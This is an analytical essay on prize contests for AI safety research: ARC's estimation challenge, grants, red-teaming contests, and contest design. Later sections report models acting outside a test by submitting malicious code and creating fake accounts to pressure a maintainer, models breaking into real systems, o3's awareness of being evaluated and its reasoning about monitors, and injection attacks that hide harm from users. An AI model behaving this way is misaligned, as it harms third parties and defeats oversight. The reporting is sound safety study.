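ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, which began in June 2026, sets a mathematical problem whose answer the organisers can compute as accurately as they like. ARC runs it with the contest platform AIcrowd. The networks in the contest are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of numbers called weights, and replaces any negative result with zero. In symbols,

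h₀ = X

hₖ = max(0, Wₖhₖ₋₁) for each layer k

where X is a list of random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve and Wₖ is the grid of weights in layer k. The organisers choose the weights at random too. An entrant's program receives the weights and has to estimate

E[h(X)]

which is the average output of each unit in the last layer over all the inputs the network might get.

The obvious method is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The organisers ran each network about a billion times to get their reference answers, but entrants' computing budget covers only about 65,000 runs. A white-box method instead uses the network's weights to calculate how the spread of possible values changes from one layer to the next.

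Hilton and colleagues would eventually like to know whether a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testing the system on a huge number of inputs may not reveal this, because it might recognise that it is being tested and behave well, a problem known as evaluation awareness. A method that worked from the system's weights would not depend on fooling it.

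The contest is a long way from that goal because a random network has no hidden behavior to find. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the next step is to keep the estimates accurate as training changes the weights. Hilton expects that step to be much harder. ARC already had a method that beat sampling on wide random networks without running them, but it stopped working well as the number of layers grew.

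Some readers of the announcement asked for trained networks instead of random ones. ARC's researchers replied that entrants could then use a lot of computing power to fit a predictor to many trained examples, and that a real analysis of the weights would have trouble competing with it. They also argued that a trained network keeps all the messiness of a random one and adds more structure, so a method that fails on random networks is not ready for trained ones. That is a reasonable argument for starting with random networks, but it does not show that success would carry over to trained ones, and ARC itself calls the plan a bet.

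### How the scoring works

AIcrowd ranks programs by

score = MSE × max(0.1, C/B)

averaged over many networks, with the lowest score winning. MSE is the mean squared error of the estimates for the last layer, C is the computation used and B is the budget. For plain sampling with N inputs, the error is about v/N and the computation is cN, where v is the variance of the output and c is the cost of one run. Multiplying them gives

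(v/N) × (cN/B) = vc/B

Because the number of samples cancels out, a team can't improve its score by taking more of them. Its score gets worse if it uses less than a tenth of the budget. To do better, its method has to get more accuracy from each operation than plain sampling does, and ARC wants to know whether a method can do that.

The organisers changed the networks between phases. The table draws on AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

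| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in each layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Prizes for best scores | None | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for best algorithmic idea | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

To collect a prize, a team must publish its code under an open-source licence, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*. If it refuses, the money goes to the next team.

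### Entrants who beat the meter

The score depends on an accurate measure of computation, and many entrants found ways to cheat it. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) lists the main ones. The software that counted operations gave a 64-bit multiplication the same count as a 32-bit one, so a program could pack two numbers into one and get two results from a single counted multiplication. It didn't count data movement, so a program could look up answers in a large table without adding to its total. AIcrowd also counted work done outside this software by the second, at roughly the speed of one processor core, but gave programs 16 virtual processors to do it with.

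AIcrowd raised the rates, limited entrants' own code to one core and regraded the affected entries. It did not disqualify people just for finding a loophole, and it offered prizes of $500 to $5,000 for helpful contributions such as bug reports. Several entrants reported or fixed errors in the meter. One entrant calculated that, even after the repairs, work done outside the meter was still charged at only about half the proper rate. AIcrowd banned work outside the meter for Phase 2.

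Other entrants tuned their programs to the 50 networks whose results they could see. AIcrowd allowed this but planned to decide the prizes on new networks, so the tuning should not have helped. The new networks were a hidden test, like DARPA's secret desert route, with the advantage that a computer can generate more of them at almost no cost.

Other entrants helped identify suspect scores. jamesrahenry, a security engineer who placed 133rd of 311 in Phase 1, reports in *Predicting a network without running* that two entries led the public ranking with scores about a thousand times better than any published method could explain. Teams worked out how accurate a legitimate method could be and concluded that the scores could not be genuine. The organisers later removed both entries.

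### What ARC got for its money

The best methods in Phase 1 mostly used sampling, although Hilton and colleagues had strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid it. According to jamesrahenry, at least four teams adopted the same set of 66,048 evenly spread inputs, and one participant proved that this set was within 0.023% of the best possible in its class. Another team replaced every approximation in the standard white-box method with the true value and found that even this version would have placed only about fifth.

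That is useful information about networks of this shape, but it wasn't what ARC had hoped to learn. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give white-box methods a better chance. By mid-November, the latest topics on AIcrowd's forum included more than two dozen write-ups from Phase 2, but no announcement of the winners. Most of the titles refer to white-box methods, so the change seems to have shifted people's effort towards them. The forum is not a fair sample, however, because people competing for the separate prize for ideas were the most likely to write up their work.

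ARC judges that prize at its own discretion. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or code nobody can decipher, and that a written explanation greatly improves an entry's chances. A fifth of the announced $150,000 therefore depends on expert opinion, even in a contest with an exact score. The prize also gives teams a reason to explain their methods. One Phase 1 write-up counted 864 graded entries that had scored better than its own, almost all of them undocumented.

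ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, and jamesrahenry reports that nearly every late write-up describes experiments run largely by AI agents under human direction. One entrant produced an 82-page report without opening a code editor.

ARC's researchers and visitors spent about a person-year on a related conjecture, that some white-box method can always beat sampling by at least a small margin. Just as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) write in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the counterexample does not refute the weaker principle behind ARC's research, that such a method can always at least match sampling. But they call the effort a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving a formal problem of this kind. ARC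 now puts more work into concepts, writing and infrastructure.

Sponsors face a similar choice between formal problems and conceptual questions. Formal problems with automatic scoring are the easiest to offer prizes for, but they are also the ones AI systems are most likely to solve soon without a prize. A prize may still be worthwhile if it gets people to apply those systems to the right problem. Conceptual questions may need human researchers for longer, but judges find the answers hard to assess.

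### Paying for finished work and for inspections

*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* promised prizes for work done in 2026 on corrigibility, with $40,000 to be awarded at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December. Researchers did not have to apply, and almost anything that advanced understanding of the subject was eligible, from formal proofs to public opinion surveys.

These prizes are retroactive for work finished before the announcement and closer to inducement prizes, with a very loose goal, for later work. The fund's only manager writes in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* of being new to grantmaking. Because there is one judge and no fixed criteria, researchers can hardly estimate their chance of winning, so the money will probably go mostly to people who already wanted to study corrigibility. According to the fund's announcement, very few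 people work directly on corrigibility, and the manager hopes the prizes will also signal that it is important.

In October 2026, a non-profit called SFC offered a much larger prize, of between $5 million and $20 million, to non-governmental bodies for getting leading AI laboratories to inspect one another's safety, according to the Chinese news report *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026). The inspections cover dangers that arise before a company releases a model, such as the model being stolen or escaping its closed test environment.

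The investor Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million. He will add up to $5 million more, apparently $1 for every $2 from other donors, which would explain the $20 million maximum.

Each inspection involves three organisations. An independent supervisor with expertise in auditing AI starts the inspection and is responsible for it. A rival laboratory works for the supervisor as a contractor, providing specialists, computing power and its own AI systems. The inspected laboratory agrees to take part so that it can improve its safety and earn trust. If two laboratories inspect each other, each of the two inspections needs all three roles.

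The inspections have a supervisor because neither laboratory is neutral. A rival has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them, but it might also want to learn trade secrets, and two companies inspecting each other could agree to be lenient. DARPA dealt with a similar conflict in 2003 when it took the emergency stop away from the teams. The supervisor has less power than DARPA had, though, because it needs the inspected company's consent.

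Verifying that an inspection took place is fairly easy, but telling whether it was thorough is much harder. A supervisor that finds nothing may have examined a safe laboratory or done a poor job. The prize money could pay for a capable auditing organisation, but it is small next to what a leading laboratory spends, so companies will presumably take part only if they want the trust or protection that inspections could bring. They have some reason to take part, since a dangerous model that escapes from one laboratory could harm the others.

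### The comparison with grants

The UK Alignment Project, a grant programme led by the British government's AI Security Institute, pays for research in advance. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

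The fund has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This money must also cover later rounds, so the 60 projects will receive less than £450,000 each on average. The UK AI Security Institute gives each project up to £1 million, and occasionally more.

| Programme | Entries or applications | Awards | Money available or paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
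| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | About $2,500 |
| White-Box Estimation, Phase 1 | 311 | 4 planned | $50,000 | $161 |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | Under £27 million | Under £34,000 |

The last column gives p × V from the entry formula for an average entrant. In the prize contests, that amount would pay for at most a few days of a researcher's time, so entrants must have been working mainly for other reasons, such as interest, reputation or a paper they meant to write anyway. These incentives were enough to produce short proposals, benchmarks and a lot of clever programming, but they would not fund a year of a researcher's work, which a grant can do.

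The usual argument for prizes is that they find people a committee would overlook. The UK programme's grants also reached well beyond the established field, into economics, cognitive science and mathematics. One went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour and are now applying the same tools to AI systems. But the institute assessed each team's ability, so someone with a good idea and no track record would probably have found it harder to win a grant than one of ARC's prizes.

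Grantmakers can choose to take that risk. The Corrigibility Research Fund set out to give between $50,000 and $150,000 in its first round of grants. In *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, it acknowledged that many recipients were not established in AI safety and might deliver little, but it considered this a good sign because it wanted to bring outsiders into the field. Tallinn also mostly gives grants. Twelve evaluators in three groups advised on one round of these, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

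A prize for ideas has less of an advantage over grants than a prize for a working machine. DARPA did not need to know in advance whether an insurance company could build a driverless vehicle, because it could see whether the vehicle crossed the desert. The judges of an alignment essay, like grant reviewers, have to predict whether the idea will work, and they are likely to make the same mistakes. The UK institute spread the risk of wrong predictions over 60 projects and paid for the work that could test them.

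## Contests that pay people to break AI systems

Contests that pay people to break AI systems are much easier to judge, because one confirmed failure is enough. Deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses is called red-teaming. AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute have recently paid for several large public red-teaming contests. An older contest design would also have paid the people whose systems withstood the attacks.

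### A prize for lasting 90 days

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced that earlier contest on behalf of researchers at Google and OpenAI. Entrants had to write a program to tell pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles. People find this very easy, and the image classifiers of the time could also do it unless someone was trying to fool them.

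*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed detailed rules for such a contest. A defender's program could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers could submit any image. A single image broke the defence if at least three human judges all agreed that it showed a bird and the program confidently answered "bicycle", or the reverse. Accuracy on other images could not make up for a confident error, whereas DARPA's traffic penalties in 2007 let a fast car make up for an infraction.

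Half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days. The other half would go, in small amounts, to attackers who broke defences that nobody had broken before. The 90 days would begin only when a defence had a bounty on it, which the organisers called a stake. Every few weeks, a review board would choose the most promising defences and fund their stakes. A team could also stake its own defence, and would get its money back if nobody broke it.

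A team's willingness to stake its own money looks like a sign of confidence, but that depends on the amounts. If D is the defender prize, S is the stake and b is the team's estimate of the chance that somebody will break its defence, the team expects to gain

(1 − b) × D − b × S

which is positive whenever b is less than D/(D + S). The organisers never settled the size of the pool, but with a prize of $50,000 and a stake of $5,000, a team should stake its defence even if it thinks there is a 90% chance of losing. The same amounts would also tempt people to collude. An attacker with a winning image could earn $5,000 by submitting it, while the defender would lose the chance of $50,000, so both would do better if the defender paid the attacker to keep quiet. The review board could withhold prizes for cheating, but it would have to find out first.

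Defenders had to publish their code and trained models, so a team couldn't win by hiding how its program worked. The organisers would publish each week's attacks, and every new defence had to withstand all earlier attacks.

To enter, a program had to classify 80% of a hidden set of ordinary pictures without error, so defenders could not abstain on everything. After that, the program could abstain on any image an attacker sent. A program that abstained whenever a picture looked slightly unusual might therefore have won, although it would have been little use for recognising a bicycle at an odd angle. The Cyber Grand Challenge handled the same problem better by measuring throughout the contest whether each program still worked.

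### What became of the 2018 contest

The organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed sets of attacks, and would start the main contest only when somebody had conclusively beaten them. They expected the warm-up to attract defences that worked only against those attacks. To show this, they wrote a defence a few lines long that stopped two of the three sets.

In December 2019, fifteen months after the announcement, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a program that scored 100% on every test. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still describes the organisers as checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to *unrestricted-adversarial-examples* on Good First Issue, a listing of open-source projects. There is no sign that the main contest began or that anybody won the defender prize. The organisers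 don't seem to have explained why, and nobody has tried the design, so the outcome is not evidence against it.

The prize might well have gone unclaimed for years. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that research on attacks against machine learning has stalled, describes even the field's "toy" problems as largely unsolved, including resistance to small changes in an image. It also argues that the equivalent problems for language models are harder to define. People may disagree about whether an AI assistant's answer was harmful, whereas everyone can agree on whether a picture shows a bird.

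A contest with both attackers and defenders did go ahead in 2024, on a smaller problem with a clear answer. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes how each defending team added instructions and filters to a language model to stop it from revealing a secret. Defenders had to finalise their work before the attacks began. Attackers could practise freely, then had a limited number of scored attempts. Outsiders could take part as defenders because they did not need to retrain the model.

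### Paying only the attackers

The largest recent contests have no prize for defenders. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs them on a website called the Arena, where people try to make AI models break their rules.

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, it ran a contest on AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions for a user. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. Participants attacked 22 models without being told their names, trying to produce any of 44 target behaviours, such as leaking confidential records or making a forbidden purchase. AI judges gave instant verdicts, and institute staff heard appeals.

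The rules, set out in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided the $171,800 as follows.

| Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | The people with the most successful attacks, in weekly and overall rankings |
| $45,000 | Everyone with a successful attack, in proportion to their number of successes |
| $25,800 | The first person to produce all of a week's target behaviours in a given model, at $300 a time |
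| $10,000 | Twenty people who reported the most cases of a model refusing a harmless request |
| $5,000 | The first 50 newcomers to succeed, at $100 each |

The prize for refusals dealt with the same problem as the 80% rule of 2018, since a model that refused everything would be impossible to break. But it only rewarded people for reporting refusals and did not change how the models ranked.

Each participant could count only one success for each combination of model and behaviour. This stopped people from earning money by repeating one attack and gave them a reason to try many models. It also limited how many successes a person could have. According to Gray Swan (2025), the top five participants tied on 924 successes and were ranked by speed. The tie suggests that they had run out of targets. The person in fourth place won the most money, $9,262, by doing better in the other categories.

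*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to break AI models, of which over 62,000 succeeded. They broke every model on every behaviour tested. Only 161 participants won money, and the top ten received almost a third of it.

A successor contest focused on indirect prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions and is also tested by the AgentDojo benchmark. Anthropic proposed the contest, and the UK institute and several AI companies sponsored it. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no trace of this in the agent's final answer to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

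| | Spring 2025 | Reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | About $86 |
| Prize money per success | Under $3 | Under $5 |

In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, also on indirect prompt injection. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors of the $300,000 in prizes, but not the UK institute. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. He said the Arena's community of about 15,000 would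 have shrunk without a lot of work to keep people interested. The relaunched site therefore offers beginners' exercises, training certificates and a route into paid testing.

Companies also run their own programmes. In December 2024, Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) offered the top four teams a total of $10,000 for getting past defences that Microsoft had chosen. Each combination of task, model and defence was a separate level. Teams earned extra points for levels that few others had solved, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). This encouraged them to attack the strongest defences, whereas Gray Swan's main ranking gave equal credit for breaking weak and strong models. Other companies use bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. *Security Challenges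 in AI Agent Deployment* cites one for model safety that Anthropic expanded in 2024.

### What the sponsors got for their money

The average participant's expected winnings, p × V in the entry formula, were $86. That would hardly pay for a day's work, so the sponsors could not have hired these testers at that rate. As with the prizes for ideas, people must have been competing mostly for side benefits, which in 2025 included fast-tracked job interviews for the top ten. The sponsors also paid to build and judge the contests, and the prize totals don't include those costs.

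Staff who attack their own company's models may share the same blind spots, and they usually can't test a rival's unreleased model. The contests let hundreds of independent people attack models from several companies under the same conditions. In the second contest, each participant saw the models under different random names, so people could not concentrate on a company they disliked. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

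The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help people choose between models. It also points out that human attackers adapt to each defence, while a fixed list of test questions soon goes out of date.

In 2025, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models from the public at the request of the companies that had made them. A buyer could learn that attacks succeeded against one anonymous model about three times as often as against the most resistant one, but not which company sold it. This is a serious weakness if customers are supposed to rely on the results, because the companies were paying for a test of their own products.

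The companies that paid for the 2025 contest also got the full set of attacks, which they could use to test later models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 public contests so far, and Gray Swan uses attacks from them to test new models.

Collecting more attacks may be less useful than it seems. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large dataset may repeat the same attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but they would still have counted a copy with a few words changed as a new attack.

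These contests paid nothing for repairs, whereas DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid more for patches than for proofs of flaws. An outsider can't patch a commercial language model, because only the company can retrain it. The Arena's sponsors received a list of failures and could decide what to do about them. They have commercial reasons to act, and Fredrikson says the leading companies have made their models substantially more robust since the Arena opened in 2024. He may be right, but he sells testing to those companies, and it is impossible to tell how much of any improvement came from the contests.

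### Why attack counts are not failure rates

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest. This rate does not measure how often AI agents fail in ordinary use or under attack.

Attackers choose their inputs, so the rate at which they make a system fail does not measure how often it fails in ordinary use. Suppose an AI assistant mishandles one ordinary email in a million, always because of the same rare feature. By the 3/n rule, a tester using ordinary emails would need to try three million without a failure to show that the failure rate was no higher than one in a million. An attacker who discovered the feature could put it in every email and make the assistant fail every time.

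The rule is no more useful when attacks fail. If 100,000 attacks on a model all failed, 3/n would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the success rate. But the formula assumes that the next attempt will be like the earlier ones, and the next attacker may think of something new that works every time.

Dziemian and colleagues' data shows how much the result depends on what one counts. The table compares the models with the lowest and highest success rates in the contest. For the last row, the researchers took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on every model that could run them.

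| What the percentage measures | Lowest-rate model | Highest-rate model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which any attack succeeded | 35% | 100% |
| Collected attacks that succeeded | 2.5% | 45% |

Two other models did worse on the last measure than the one in the right-hand column, with rates above 50%. The strongest model stayed in first place throughout, so the contest is better evidence about which models are harder to break than about how often any of them will fail. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as measures of security in real use. Attackers in the contest could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so their attempts would probably succeed less often. But a company whose agents read thousands of emails a day could suffer many failures even at a rate of 0.5%.

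Payment rules also affect the counts. In spring 2025, the number of attempts per model ranged from about 14,000 to 119,000. OpenAI's o3 had the fewest successful attacks, 349, but only because Gray Swan added it near the end. Five other models had lower success rates. The two with the lowest rates received the most attempts, presumably because participants quickly got their one paid success on an easy model and then kept trying on the hard ones. If Gray Swan had paid for repeats, anyone with a reliable attack could have submitted it thousands of times and pushed a model's success rate towards 100%.

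The size of the prize matters most when nobody succeeds. Suppose a skilled attacker would need two weeks, worth $6,000, to attempt a new kind of attack, and thinks it has a one-in-five chance of working. Ignoring side benefits, the attempt is worthwhile only if the prize is more than $30,000. If the prize is $300, the attacker does something else and the system stays unbroken. The 2018 contest would have had this problem, since it offered attackers only a small prize for breaking each defence and would have counted 90 days without a successful attack as a victory for the defender.

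A long period without a successful attack is good evidence of security only if capable people were trying, and Fredrikson's remarks suggest that such people are becoming harder to find. A sponsor could keep raising the prize until somebody succeeded, to estimate roughly how much a successful attack costs. A company could use that estimate to judge whether criminals are likely to attempt one, but not to determine how often the system fails.

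## Which features of the Grand Challenge suit a safety contest

A sponsor who pays only attackers learns how AI systems fail but gives nobody a direct reason to build safer ones. To create that incentive, the sponsor could borrow from the design of DARPA's races. The table lists nine features of that design, with a verdict on whether each suits a safety contest.

| Feature | What it did in the races | What a safety contest would need | Does it transfer? |
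|---|---|---|---|
| Public, physical test | Let anyone see that a vehicle could cross the desert | A run whose outcome settles whether a system is safe | Not at all |
| Hidden course | Stopped teams from rehearsing the route | Fresh tests that entrants can't predict and their systems can't recognise as tests | In part |
| Staged selection | Cut 195 applicants to 23 finalists | Cheap early tests that predict later results | Whole |
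| Repetition after failure | Gave teams a reason to fix what had broken | New hidden tests each time, and money for several rounds | Whole |
| Winner-takes-all | Concentrated the money and publicity on one team | A ranking accurate enough to pick out a single best entry | In part |
| Development funding | Helped teams without rich sponsors build a car for 2007 | Grants, computing power and access to leading models | Whole |
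| Published methods | Let later engineers learn from every team | Methods that are safe to publish | In part |
| Safety equipment run by the organiser | Gave the decision to stop a vehicle to people with no stake in its winning | Isolation from the internet, live monitoring and a stop control, all out of the entrants' hands | Whole |
| Open entry | Attracted teams that no committee would have chosen | A problem whose best solver is hard to predict, and vetting where the work is dangerous | In part |

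### What a public run can prove

After the 2005 race, DARPA told Congress that the finishers had shown "conclusively" that driverless vehicles could cross rough ground at useful speeds and distances. It also wrote that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge". Both statements were fair, because finishing the race showed that a vehicle could make the crossing, not that it was safe.

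The desert was also much like the places where the military wanted to use the vehicles. Organisers of an AI safety test usually have to simulate the conditions of real use, because the worst failures would harm somebody if they happened there. A public final may still be worth holding for the publicity, as long as the sponsor presents the winner as the system that did best in the test and not as a safe one.

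Staged selection is easier to copy. At its first site visit in May 2005, Princeton University's car followed its satellite route but failed to avoid several rubbish bins. DARPA made the team an alternate and visited again in August, according to Princeton's *2005 Grand Challenge*, and the car later reached the final. A safety contest can reject entries at an early stage with even less effort, since a system that fails badly on 50 tests doesn't need another 5,000.

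Repeating a contest is also cheaper with software than with trucks, but it carries a risk DARPA did not face. If entrants train their systems on each round's failures, the systems may learn to avoid only the failures that organisers can detect. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) raises a similar concern about developers turning misbehaviour caught in real use into tests and then training models to do better on them. Later rounds therefore need new kinds of test as well as new questions.

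### Penalties or a gate

DARPA used both penalty scoring and disqualification in 2007, and the choice between them can decide who wins. Suppose a sponsor wants an AI agent that does office work without leaking confidential records. The hidden test has 1,000 tasks, 200 of which give the agent a chance to leak something. An agent earns a point for each task it completes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
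| Tasks completed | 920 | 780 |
| Leaks | 6 | 0 |
| Score if each leak costs 10 points | 860 | 780 |
| Score if any leak disqualifies | Disqualified | 780 |

Agent A wins under penalty scoring and Agent B wins under a pass-or-fail gate. Agent A completed 140 more tasks, so it stays ahead under penalty scoring as long as the sponsor deducts fewer than 140/6, or about 23, points per leak. The sponsor therefore has to decide whether a leak is worse than 23 unfinished tasks. Weighing leaks against tasks is reasonable if the agent has revealed the date of an office party, but not if it has revealed a patient's medical history.

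Penalties suit faults that are common, minor and easy to count. They also suit an early round in which every entrant has serious faults, because a pass/fail gate would leave the sponsor with no winner and no ranking. A gate is better for harm that good work elsewhere can't make up for. The sponsor still has to score performance among the systems that pass, because an agent could avoid leaking anything by doing nothing.

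A gate gives an entrant that expects to pass no reason to become safer, just as the desert races didn't reward driving more carefully than the rules required. Passing a strict gate on a short test also depends heavily on luck. An agent that leaks at 1% of its opportunities has a 13% chance of getting through 200 of them without a leak, and if twenty such agents enter, there is a 94% chance that at least one passes. An agent that leaks a tenth as often still fails 18% of the time.

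Adding more tests doesn't solve this if the sponsor still requires a perfect record. With 2,000 opportunities to leak, the better agent would pass only 14% of the time. If the sponsor allowed up to five leaks, the better agent would pass 98% of the time and the worse one less than once in 10,000 attempts. The looser rule distinguishes the two agents far better, though a sponsor might be embarrassed to announce that five leaks are acceptable.

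For most AI contests, the best default is probably a gate for severe failures with penalties for lesser ones.

### How many entrants, and how many prizes

Open entry brings more attempts but less effort from each entrant. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects using records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their solutions.

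TopCoder divided each event's entrants into online "rooms" of up to 20 people who competed directly with one another. Some people signed up but never appeared, so rooms working on the same problem had different numbers of competitors. The researchers compared these rooms, adjusting for the contestants' skill ratings. Their data covered 645 problems and 9,661 contests, each consisting of one room working on one problem. Almost all rooms had 15 to 20 people.

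| What the researchers measured | Change with each extra competitor |
|---|---|
| Average score | −4.63 points |
| Winning score, all problems | −0.88 points, not statistically significant |
| Winning score, problems from one field of knowledge | −5.46 points |
| Winning score, problems combining several fields | +2.19 points |

The average score in a room was about 283 points, and going from 15 competitors to 20 lowered it by 23 points, or 8%. The winning score hardly changed overall, because the larger number of attempts nearly made up for the reduced effort. On problems that combined fields, extra competitors seem to have improved the best result, but this gain is the sum of two estimates, −5.46 and +7.65 points, with standard errors of 2.44 and 3.10, so the true gain could easily be zero. There is stronger evidence that the effect of extra competitors differed between the two kinds of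 problem.

In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 contestants and found that most did worse against more rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* offers a theoretical reason why the most skilled improve. A larger field probably contains a stronger best rival, so an expert has to work harder to win.

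Boudreau and colleagues recommend unrestricted entry only for highly uncertain problems. Much alignment research fits that description, since it draws on several fields and nobody knows which approach will work. A contest to repair a familiar type of software flaw might do better with a few invited teams. However, their evidence comes from rooms of 20 people working for 75 minutes, which is very different from hundreds of teams working for a year.

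A sponsor can get some of both benefits. DARPA opened the 2005 race to many applicants at the video stage, when they had little to lose, and let only 23 into the final. Entry was not completely open, because team leaders had to be US citizens. A sponsor could instead copy TopCoder and split a large field into groups with their own prizes. Boudreau and colleagues suggest keeping the number of rivals secret until the contest ends.

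According to economic theory reviewed in the same study, a single prize works well for entrants of similar ability who don't mind risk, while several prizes work better when abilities differ and entrants dislike risk. An AI safety contest might attract both students and well-funded laboratories, which favours several prizes, as does the difficulty of ranking the best few entries accurately. A sponsor who wants a usable safeguard should probably split the prize money, but one who cares most about novelty could reasonably offer it all to the winner.

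### Keeping the test under control

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, then its standard practice but no longer. The institute reported no real-world harm.

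Anthropic also found four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the partner had set up the tests incorrectly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the incidents in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

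A DARPA crew followed each robot and could stop it within seconds. Organisers of an AI contest need controls that work just as quickly, because searching for problems months later can't prevent them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm regardless of how the model behaves.

Taking control away from the entrants may not be enough. In 2003, the teams had the conflict of interest, because pressing the stop button could lose them the race, but in these incidents the people who set up the tests created the danger. Organisers have some reason to take such risks, because testing a model with internet access gives a more realistic picture of what it can do. A sponsor could therefore put a separate body, with no interest in the results, in charge of isolation and the stop control.

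### Systems that can recognise a test

An AI model may be able to behave safely only while it is being tested, which Stanley, the car that won the 2005 race, could not do. This is the most serious objection to copying the races.

OpenAI studied a stage of its o3 model's training that came before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. The model also reasoned more about how hidden graders or monitors might judge it.

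Later training made the results look much better but no easier to interpret. One test gives the model a strong incentive to falsify records. Between the end of the early stage and o3's release, the model's rate of misbehaviour on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its rate of reasoning about graders and monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down such reasoning. Judges of a safety contest would have the same difficulty interpreting a near-perfect score.

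UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 simulated scenarios in which models worked as research agents inside an AI company. None attempted sabotage unprompted. But when asked, all could reliably distinguish the scenarios from records of real use, so the institute could not rule out that recognising the test had changed their behaviour.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the resulting gap as

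ED = P_T − P_D

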